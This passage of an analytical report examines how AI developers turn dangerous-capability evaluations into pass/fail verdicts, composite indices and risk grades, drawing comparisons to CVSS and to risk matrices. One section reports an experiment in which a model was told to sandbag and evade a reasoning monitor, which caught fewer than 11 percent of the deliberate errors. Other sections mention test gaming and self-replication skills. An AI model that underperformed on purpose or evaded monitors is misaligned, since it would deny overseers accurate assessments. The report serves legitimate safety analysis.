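- it had made at least an informal forecast of how much scores would rise before the next assessment.

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It warned in a footnote that for a long period the company might be unable to show that models were close to a threshold but also unable to rule out that they had crossed it.

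That period began eight days after version 2.2 took effect. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required at the lower weapons threshold, including filters to block help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it.

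This rule gives a company reason to test thoroughly, because weak tests leave it paying for safeguards it may not need. If the company had to add safeguards only after someone proved a model was dangerous, weak tests would save it money.

But "cannot rule out" can mean that the model is strong or that the tests are too easy, and a reader can't tell which. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. To set an upper bound, testers need tasks that the model reliably fails. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, and METR could not set a bound. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so from testing alone.

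METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The results also fitted the trend in AI progress, and Anthropic had supplied a little extra evidence that supported the conclusion. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on extrapolation and on information from the developer, and METR wanted more time and evidence. Someone who heard only that METR thought the model was "likely unable" to automate research would not know that METR had run out of hard tasks.

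### The verdict on Astra

OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before, from evidence only a few days old, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring all the work it did as an agent, and paused any internal use that did not yet meet the new rules.

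On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's evidence shows how much work it can take to turn "cannot rule out" into a firm answer. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws.

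OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

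The outside evidence was less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires either attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new kinds of attack against hardened targets. Two successes in OpenAI's laboratory and none in Irregular's tests could support either verdict. OpenAI chose the more cautious one, which was probably right given what Astra had done to the browser and the operating system. It published both sets of results in the system card but did not explain how it reconciled them.

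Little of this reached general readers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary published at the launch, described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. It left out Irregular's finding, the doubts about ExploitBench, the time the attacks took, and the other two verdicts, which were High for biology and below High for AI research. The short verdict may therefore have made the model seem more capable than some of the evidence suggested, whereas people who worry about pass/fail reporting usually expect it to make models seem less capable than they are.

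The public also can't check the decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's leadership relied on an internal report, and the company published only a summary because it thought some details might help attackers.

### What the verdict leaves out

A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how close a model came to the threshold or whether it came closer than earlier models, and a government planning for next year's models would want to know both. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, and Astra set off none of the alarms. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against an alarm of 0.600. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, the best version scored 0.45 against an alarm of 0.75. Both results count as "below", though the first is much closer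 to its alarm. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the virus shell test, so Astra was no closer to that alarm.

Developers themselves consider how far a model is from a threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

The verdict also doesn't show how confident the developer is in the threshold. OpenAI wrote that setting an alarm threshold was "difficult" for three of its four design tests. It called those alarms preliminary and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The three tests were also new, so outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI chose the alarms before it saw the scores.

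Older tests had worse problems. In one that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some test versions of the model inferred this from a file setting with "single_true" in its name. Astra scored zero, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent and picking one protein at random would average 20 percent. A zero on this test counts as a pass, but it is poor evidence that a model lacks biological skill.

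Third, a pass or fail verdict omits the possibility that weak elicitation lowered the score. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it. Better elicitation would only push the score higher, so it could overturn a verdict of "below the threshold" but not one of "above the threshold".

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Astra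 was following instructions in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it sandbagged on its real tests. But anyone who clears a model because of a low score is assuming that the model didn't sandbag, and OpenAI is now less able to check that assumption.

Finally, a pass or fail result leaves out harm below the threshold. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people or cost $20 billion would be a national disaster but would fall outside that definition. OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms, but someone who reads only "below High" learns nothing about such harms.

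### Do the published results support the verdicts?

In June 2025 the website AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims. Models often scored well on the tests, and the companies seldom explained why the models were safe despite those scores. The site also argued that the companies were eliciting their models' capabilities poorly and publishing too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

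Astra's system card shows that reporting has improved in several ways. For the High threshold in biology, readers can see the score that would raise concern on each test, how human experts performed and how much refusals changed the model's score. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI explains what each test stands in for, and it ran most of them on a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. It also published outside testers' results, including some that were awkward for the company. SecureBio reported that Astra had produced the first answer it had seen earn full marks on a test of evading DNA order screening, though its experts doubted that the method was practical.

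The reasoning from scores to verdicts still has gaps. A model has Critical biology capability if it meets either of two conditions, and all four of OpenAI's tests concern the first, helping experts design something new. None tests whether a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known threat without human help. The test results don't establish that Astra can't do this, though OpenAI may have other good reasons to think so.

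AI research is a clearer example. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but its discussion didn't give the threshold or explain why it was above 78 percent. Since High means as useful as a good mid-career engineer, many readers would expect a model that fixes three quarters of such bugs to be at least close to it. The 2025 criticism still holds on this point.

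### What a promise is worth

The best argument for thresholds is that a company can commit to them before it knows what it will have to give up to meet them. By the time a model is ready, the company has spent heavily on it and has customers waiting, so it will be tempted to interpret mixed evidence in the model's favor. A threshold written a year earlier makes it harder to do this without anyone noticing.

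Astra shows some of this working. OpenAI had defined Critical long before it had a model that might meet the definition. When it couldn't rule out that Astra did, it delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what was being monitored, and that the company's largest planned training run of one type was on hold. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold doesn't fully explain these measures.

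Outsiders can also check OpenAI's handling of Astra against its framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and let other work continue. This complied with the framework only if those rules were the Critical standard, which OpenAI's announcements left unclear. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition.

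The wording of a commitment can still leave a company a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version better than the one before, but objected that it wasn't much of a commitment because it set no level of assurance for safeguards. OpenAI alone decides when a risk is "sufficiently" minimized. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

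Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy still describes dangerous capabilities that call for stronger protection, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one company stops to add safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic also wrote that AI was changing too fast for it to specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. In 2024 it had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It said these could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate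 tests changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. It had also found fixed lists of required safeguards "overly rigid".

Anthropic replaced the old rule with a promise to issue a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still promises to delay in two cases if it develops a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. While it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

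Critics replied that Anthropic had given up a promise. Some people had understood the earlier policy as a commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous, and had defended the company or made career decisions on that basis. The critics argued that a policy was never really a commitment if the company could rewrite it when it became inconvenient. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always expected the policy to change, and that such commitments were mainly meant to lead to regulation, which had not arrived.

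Version 2.2 contains support for both sides. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it also described the company's approach as iterative and promised regular adjustments. Still, the critics have the stronger argument about what was lost. Fast-changing tests and rigid lists are good reasons to stop fixing the tests and safeguards in advance, but the company could still have kept a commitment not to release a model unless it could show that the model was safe enough. Only the collective action problem supports dropping that commitment. It is a serious argument, but it is unrelated to whether thresholds are a good way to report a model's abilities.

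### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, directly limits the likelihood and size of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) compares the two approaches. One of its examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

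They consider risk thresholds more principled because people care about harm, and capability is only one of its causes. But nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, whereas capabilities are at least measurable. They therefore recommend that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also think that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much, and that risk thresholds should play a larger part if estimates improve.

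A developer can derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. Suppose a government decides that no model release may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If analysts expect 20 people a year to attempt an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. The developer then asks biologists how much laboratory help would raise the chance by that much, and sets its capability threshold below that level.

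Every number in this chain is open to dispute. But if the analysts later expect 200 attempts a year, the allowed increase falls to 1 in 2 million, and the capability threshold clearly has to come down. A capability threshold not based on a risk threshold would stay the same, and a model could keep passing while the danger it posed grew tenfold. A capability threshold can also overstate the risk. In 2026, METR suggested that an early warning threshold might have been crossed while the risk stayed low.

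The current frameworks only partly define a risk threshold. OpenAI specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such a harm is unacceptable. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to keep risk at "acceptable levels" but did not quantify them. So when either company reports that a model has passed, readers know roughly which disasters it considered, but not how large a chance of them it was willing to accept.

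## Combining several results into one score

Capability thresholds produce a separate verdict for each kind of danger. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra separate verdicts for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Anyone who wants to rank dozens of models, or plot their progress on one graph, needs a single number for each model. Several outside organisations that track the industry therefore calculate composite scores.

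### Rescaling, weighting and combining

To build a composite, an analyst puts each result on a common scale, decides how much each one should count, and combines them. The usual formula for rescaling a result *x* is

100 × (*x* − low) / (high − low)

where "low" and "high" are the ends of the scale. Suppose a model scores 0.72 on a biology test. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, this becomes 72. If it runs from an average novice's 0.60 to an average expert's 0.80, it becomes 60. The narrower scale also makes each further gain on the test count five times as much, so the choice of scale acts as a hidden weight.

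Results reported as percentages can be percentages of different things. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 percent for chemical misuse, 6.2 percent for biological misuse and 8.0 percent for "reward hacking". The first two figures are the chance that a single attempt to break the safeguards succeeds. The third is the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated. The average of the three, 6.6 percent, is not a share of either attempts or tasks. Gray Swan publishes each result separately.

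In a weighted sum, a gain on one part can make up for a loss on another, and the weights determine how large the gain must be. When Stelling and colleagues graded developers' safety frameworks, one of their weighted sums had three parts, with weights of 70, 15 and 15 percent. Scores of 0, 0 and 10 percent came to 1.5 percent, which they rounded to 2. With these weights, a company that lost 3 points on the heaviest part could make up for it by gaining 14 on one of the others.

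The rule for combining the parts can matter even more. Suppose an evaluator rates three models from 0 to 10 on each of three hazards:

| Rule | Model C: 3, 3, 3 | Model D: 0, 0, 9 | Model E: 9, 9, 9 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 | 9 | A low rating on one hazard makes up for a high rating on another |
| Multiply, then take the cube root | 3 | 0 | 9 | Harm requires all three parts |
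| Maximum | 3 | 9 | 9 | Only the worst hazard matters |

The average gives C and D the same score, although only D has a severe hazard. Statisticians call this compensation. Multiplication is worse here, because it makes D look harmless. The maximum reflects D's severe hazard but gives E the same score, although E is dangerous in three ways. An analyst could compromise by averaging the squares of the ratings and taking the square root, which gives 3 for C, 5.2 for D and 9 for E.

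Multiplying success rates suits a sequence of steps that must all succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. A model that completed the early stages 90 percent of the time and the later ones 10 percent of the time would average 50 percent. If the two sets of stages were independent, it would complete the whole process only 9 percent of the time.

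High grades can also offset low ones in ratings of companies. Anthropic came first in a July ranking of AI companies' safety practices, with an overall grade of C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, its category for the most extreme risks. Anthropic's better grades in other categories raised its overall grade, even though good information sharing can't replace a plan to control a dangerous model.

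### Adding up small chances

When the parts are probabilities, the total depends on how they are related. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe in eight ways, each with a 1 percent chance of happening next year. If the eight are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7 percent.

Suppose a risk has eight pathways, each with a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs that year is 1 percent if they always occur together and 8 percent if no two can occur in the same year. A company could honestly call each pathway "very low" and leave open whether the total was 1 percent or 8. This matters for documents such as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which assesses eight pathways for one kind of risk and also gives an overall assessment.

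A lower total doesn't necessarily mean less risk, since the expected number of catastrophes is 0.08 in all three cases. The chance of two or more in the same year is only about 0.3 percent if the pathways are independent, but if they always occur together, there is a 1 percent chance of all eight.

Real pathways probably fall in between, because some causes affect several of them at once. For example, someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse. According to *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, much of the AI safety literature looks at models in isolation and neglects their effect on overall risk.

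Forecasters can avoid adding up separate risks by estimating the total directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of weekly forecasts made by AI models, includes a forecast of total catastrophic risk and separate forecasts for biological, cyber and other risks. Readers can check that these are consistent, since the total should never be lower than any of its parts for the same period and size of harm.

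### Two indices of AI risk

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a Risk Index with a very simple formula. It is the plain average of six test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

Risk Index = (*V* + *J* + *O* + *L* + *M* + *T*) / 6

*V* measures how useful the model's answers to sensitive virology questions are, and *J* measures how easily jailbreaks work on the model. *O* measures overconfidence on hard academic questions, and *L* measures how easily people can pressure the model into giving false answers. *M* covers deception in text-based scenarios, and *T* covers harmful actions in text adventure games.

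Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, had the lowest average, 33.6, and the Center called it the safest frontier model. But any six scores adding up to about 202 would give the same average, including a set with a much higher virology score and much lower overconfidence. The plain average also gives each test equal weight, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately. Virology makes up a sixth of the index, and the two tests of behaviour in text scenarios and games make up a third. Hacking ability has no weight because none of the six tests measures it.

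The index is a reasonable rough guide to how well a model behaves across varied tests. Calling a model the "safest" is a much larger claim, because several of the tests have little to do with severe harm.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, has a more elaborate system, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises its results for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and calculates separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Over the previous year, the highest recorded index rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control.

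The summary doesn't give the formula that turns the two scores into an index. A simple invented formula shows what any such combination can hide:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

Under this formula, a powerful model with good safeguards (capability 80, safety 75) and a weak model with poor ones (capability 25, safety 20) both have a risk score of 20. If someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely, the first model's risk rises to 80 and the second's only to 25. The first model's developer should therefore put much more effort into protecting its safeguards. If it published the model's weights, users could train the safeguards away, and the risk score of 20 would mean very little.

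Concordia also compares models without merging their capability and safety scores, by listing every model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This doesn't require deciding how much safety makes up for a given amount of capability. Most of the listed models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, which helps explain why the risk indices rose.

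Separate indices also show when risks move in different directions. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single total might have shown little change. In August, *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Danger on a single line

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, go further and treat danger as a single quantity, *y*. They assume that testers can rank their tests by the level of danger each one detects. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, which is a version of the maximum rule.

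The tests may miss something, so the estimate can be too low. The model describes this with a "test sensitivity" function, *r*(*y*), which is high where there are good tests for a level of danger and zero where there are none. If the AI system's true level of danger is *Y*, the chance that the estimate comes out at *y* or lower is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *Y*.

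Suppose the true level is 10, a developer has promised to act at 8, and the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere. The integral of the sensitivity from 8 to 10 is 1, so the chance of missing the threshold is exp(−1), or about 37 percent. On average, the estimate is about 2 too low. If there are no tests for levels above 7, the estimate can never reach 8, so the developer is certain to miss the threshold. The average error is then about 5, and it grows to 7 if the next system's true level is 12.

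Using a single dimension lets a policymaker calculate how far a set of tests is likely to lag behind the truth, and how quickly the gap will widen if nobody writes harder ones. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. METR ran out of sufficiently hard tasks for Mythos 5, which suggests that this is good advice.

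The paper supports ranking dangers by noting that evaluators expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve. That is plausible within one kind of attack, but hacking and virology have no natural order. Even within biology, the order can depend on the attacker's existing skills, as CSIS's approach implies. Suppose one model is good at fixing failed experiments and another at designing new viruses. The first may be more dangerous when a novice uses it, and the second when a state laboratory with skilled technicians does. No single value of *y* can rank the two models correctly for both attackers.

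The formula also assumes that a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level. But a model may pass such a test by cheating or remembering the answer, as OpenAI suspected Astra of doing on ExploitBench. A rule that takes the highest result is especially vulnerable to this, because one false pass sets the whole estimate. The paper also deliberately leaves out the harm that dangerous capabilities cause, so *y* doesn't measure risk.

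### What happened in computer security

Computer security has used a composite score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), since 2004. FIRST, an association of security teams, runs the system, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky's *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0* describes three groups of questions: base questions about the flaw itself, temporal questions about things that change over time, and environmental questions about the user's own systems. Each group produces a score and a "vector", a short code that preserves the separate answers.

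In version 3.1, from 2019, the base score for a flaw whose damage stays within one component is the sum of two parts:

- ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user involvement
- damage = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Each answer has a numerical value. For example, the value for the attack route is 0.85 if the attack works over the internet and 0.2 if it requires physical contact. *C*, *I* and *A* are the values for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The damage formula has the same form as the calculation for eight independent pathways. The total is rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, and a flaw that does no damage scores 0.

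A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data but not change it gets 3.89 for ease of attack and 3.60 for damage, for a combined score of 7.5. Another flaw gives an attacker complete control, but only under difficult conditions and if a user is tricked into helping. It gets 1.62 for ease and 5.87 for damage, which also comes to 7.5. A bank with secret records and a factory with dangerous machinery would probably disagree about which flaw to fix first. Such ties are unavoidable because the base questions have 2,592 possible combinations of answers and only 101 possible scores.

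*Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) brings together the main criticisms from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. One is that nobody has justified the formula. "Low" and "high" damage are ordered grades, and their order alone doesn't justify counting high about two and a half times as much as low. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) lists rules for how the scores should be ordered and seven successive base equations, which suggests that the designers of version 2 adjusted the arithmetic until it gave the order they wanted.

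The other criticism is that people mistake severity for risk. A base score doesn't show whether criminals are using a flaw, or whether the affected computer runs a hospital ward or a test laboratory. The environmental questions were meant to supply some of this information, but TechTarget's *CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System)* reports that businesses rely most on the base score. Rules can reinforce this reliance. The *User Guide* for version 3.1 notes that the payment card industry requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. This turns the composite score into a pass or fail test and gives merchants a reason to fix a flaw scoring 4.1 before one scoring 3.9, even when the second is more dangerous.

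The people who built CVSS knew it had problems. Mell and Scarfone scored a large set of vulnerabilities in *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2007) and found the system useful but deficient as a measure of impact. Art Manion, one of the Carnegie Mellon critics, said in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that he was a CVSS contributor himself.

FIRST's main reply, stated in the version 3.1 guide, was that CVSS measures severity, and that users who want to know their risk must add their own information. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped the old equation. Experts compared examples from 270 groups of similar flaws, and FIRST based the scores on the resulting order. Version 4.0 also introduced different names for scores with and without information about threats and the user's environment. These changes address part of the criticism of the formula, since the order now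 has a stated basis in expert judgement, but they don't ensure that users add the missing information.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers built an alternative that produces no score. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, is a set of decision trees, with different trees for the companies that write software, the organisations that use it, and the coordinators who handle reports of flaws. An organisation that uses the software answers four questions:

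- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- How exposed is the affected system?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How badly would an attack affect safety and the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the repair, schedule it, do it sooner than usual, or do it immediately. A hospital with an exposed system might have to act immediately on a flaw that a shop could leave until its next scheduled update. The software's maker would use a different decision tree to judge how urgently to write the repair.

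SSVC also depends on judgement, both in drawing the tree and in answering its questions, and its four actions are too few to rank a thousand flaws precisely. But a manager who disagrees with a result can find the branch that led to it and change it, whereas it is hard to know how to change a multiplier of 8.22. A tree can also give different readers different advice without implying that the flaw itself has changed.

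AI developers may soon try the same approach. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. It considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A company could use these ratings to decide which safeguard to repair first, but treating them as estimates of harm would be a mistake, for the same reasons as with CVSS.

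### When a composite is useful

A composite score is probably best used to choose which models to study, because someone looks at the details afterwards. If a safety institute can study only five of 50 new models, choosing them by a crude score may be better than picking the most famous. The institute should also include any model with one very high result, so that it doesn't miss models like D.

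Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which model gets the higher combined score. The Frontier Model Forum describes a quick comparison between a new model and an older one. If the new model scores lower on every test, its weighted average will also be lower, whatever positive weights the analyst chooses. If the results are mixed, the analyst can try several sets of weights and see whether the ranking changes. A ranking that stays the same is more trustworthy, though no choice of weights can make up for a missing test.

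Composites can also show a trend or the distance to a goal. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

A trend is only meaningful if the tests stay the same, but AI tests quickly become outdated. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes an index of general capability, along with the weight given to each test. In October it added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. With the new version, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. A reader comparing the old and new numbers could have thought that open models had suddenly fallen further behind. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index to track progress on one continuous scale.

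Publishing the parts lets readers recalculate the score with their own weights, but many won't. FedTech's *Inside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Latest Update* observed that most CVSS users looked at the score but not the measurements behind it. Evaluators could print the highest single result next to the average, so that people who read only the score still see the most important detail. Model C would then be reported as "average 3, highest 3" and model D as "average 3, highest 9".

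## Assigning a risk level in words or grades

Few readers would know how to interpret a composite score of 54, but most feel they understand "low risk". Organisations often produce such grades with a risk matrix. An analyst estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, puts each estimate in a band such as "unlikely" or "major", and reads the grade from the cell where the two bands meet.

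For example, an analyst could make a two-by-two matrix by splitting each scale at 0.5. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and a severity of 1 is the worst harm under consideration.

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 0.5 or above | Medium | High |
| Likelihood below 0.5 | Low | Medium |

People usually expect a higher grade to mean a higher expected loss (likelihood multiplied by severity). Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that it often does not.

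### Hazards in the wrong order

Suppose one hazard has a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45. Both are below the cut, so its grade is low, and its expected loss is 0.20. A second hazard has a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.10, so its grade is medium, but its expected loss is 0.055. A company that worked through its hazards from the highest grade down would deal with the second hazard first, although its expected loss is about a quarter of the first's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks and a US military standard.

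Hazards with the same grade can also differ greatly in risk, which Cox called range compression. A hazard whose likelihood and severity are both 0.01 is graded low, and so is one where both are 0.49, although the second has about 2,400 times the expected loss. This matrix is certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is low and the other is high, because a low hazard has an expected loss under 0.25 and a high one has at least 0.25. If hazards are spread evenly over the table, only one pair in eight meets that condition.

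Cox showed that a matrix can even do worse than chance. In one example, each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, so the likelier hazards are milder. Every hazard graded medium has an expected loss of at most 0.125, and every hazard graded low has a greater one. So whenever two hazards get different grades, the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. The numbers are contrived, but it is common for likelier hazards to be milder. AI-assisted scams, for example, are frequent and mostly small, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormous.

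Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions Cox worked out for a matrix's grades to agree, at least roughly, with the numerical risks. The most basic is that every hazard with the top grade must have a higher expected loss than every hazard with the bottom grade. This rules out a top-grade cell next to a bottom-grade one, since hazards near the shared edge could then be in the wrong order. Cox also required that a small change in a hazard never move it straight from the bottom grade to the top, so a matrix needs at least three grades.

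The lowest likelihood band in a risk matrix normally starts at zero, so it includes hazards so unlikely that their expected loss is close to nothing. A matrix that meets the basic condition therefore can't give its top grade to anything in that band, however severe. This is awkward for AI developers, because the disasters that worry them most are very severe and, they hope, very unlikely. A company can break the condition and accept some wrong rankings, or it can start its lowest band above zero and treat anything rarer separately.

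Grades order hazards more reliably when each band covers a tenfold range, such as 0.1 to 1 percent or 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the grade rises one step for each step up either scale. A 0.9 percent chance of 900 deaths means 8.1 expected deaths, while a 1.1 percent chance of 110 deaths gets the next grade up but means only 1.2. Hazards in neighbouring grades can therefore still be in the wrong order, with expected deaths differing by up to a factor of ten, but hazards at least two grades apart are always in the right order.

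Analysts must use judgement to describe a hazard, whatever bands they choose. Cox pointed out that nobody can objectively assign a single severity to a harm whose size is uncertain. A hacking tool that would probably cause minor damage, but might black out a country, could go in either severity band. An analyst can also lower a grade by splitting a hazard into parts. In the small matrix, an attack with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.4 is medium. If the analyst lists it as two attacks with different viruses, each with a likelihood of 0.3, both are low, though the danger hasn't changed.

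### The case for matrices

People who use matrices at work know about many of these problems. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings, but thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In Talbot's view, a matrix helps keep a workshop on track, gets people to apply roughly the same standard to each risk, and shows managers which risks are most pressing. Talbot also objects that critics study matrices in isolation from the information people put into them, much as a laboratory can establish the lethal dose of a drug without learning how people use it.

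This is a good defence of using a matrix in a meeting. If two biologists disagree about whether a novice could finish a laboratory step, having to choose a cell may reveal the disagreement. It is a weaker defence of publishing the resulting grade, because outsiders don't hear the discussion. Trials comparing teams with and without a matrix could show how much the discussion improves decisions, but in 2008 Cox found little rigorous research on this.

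### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Researchers have done much more to test words for likelihood. Most of the best evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, uses seven standard phrases and publishes a table defining them. For instance, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 percent.

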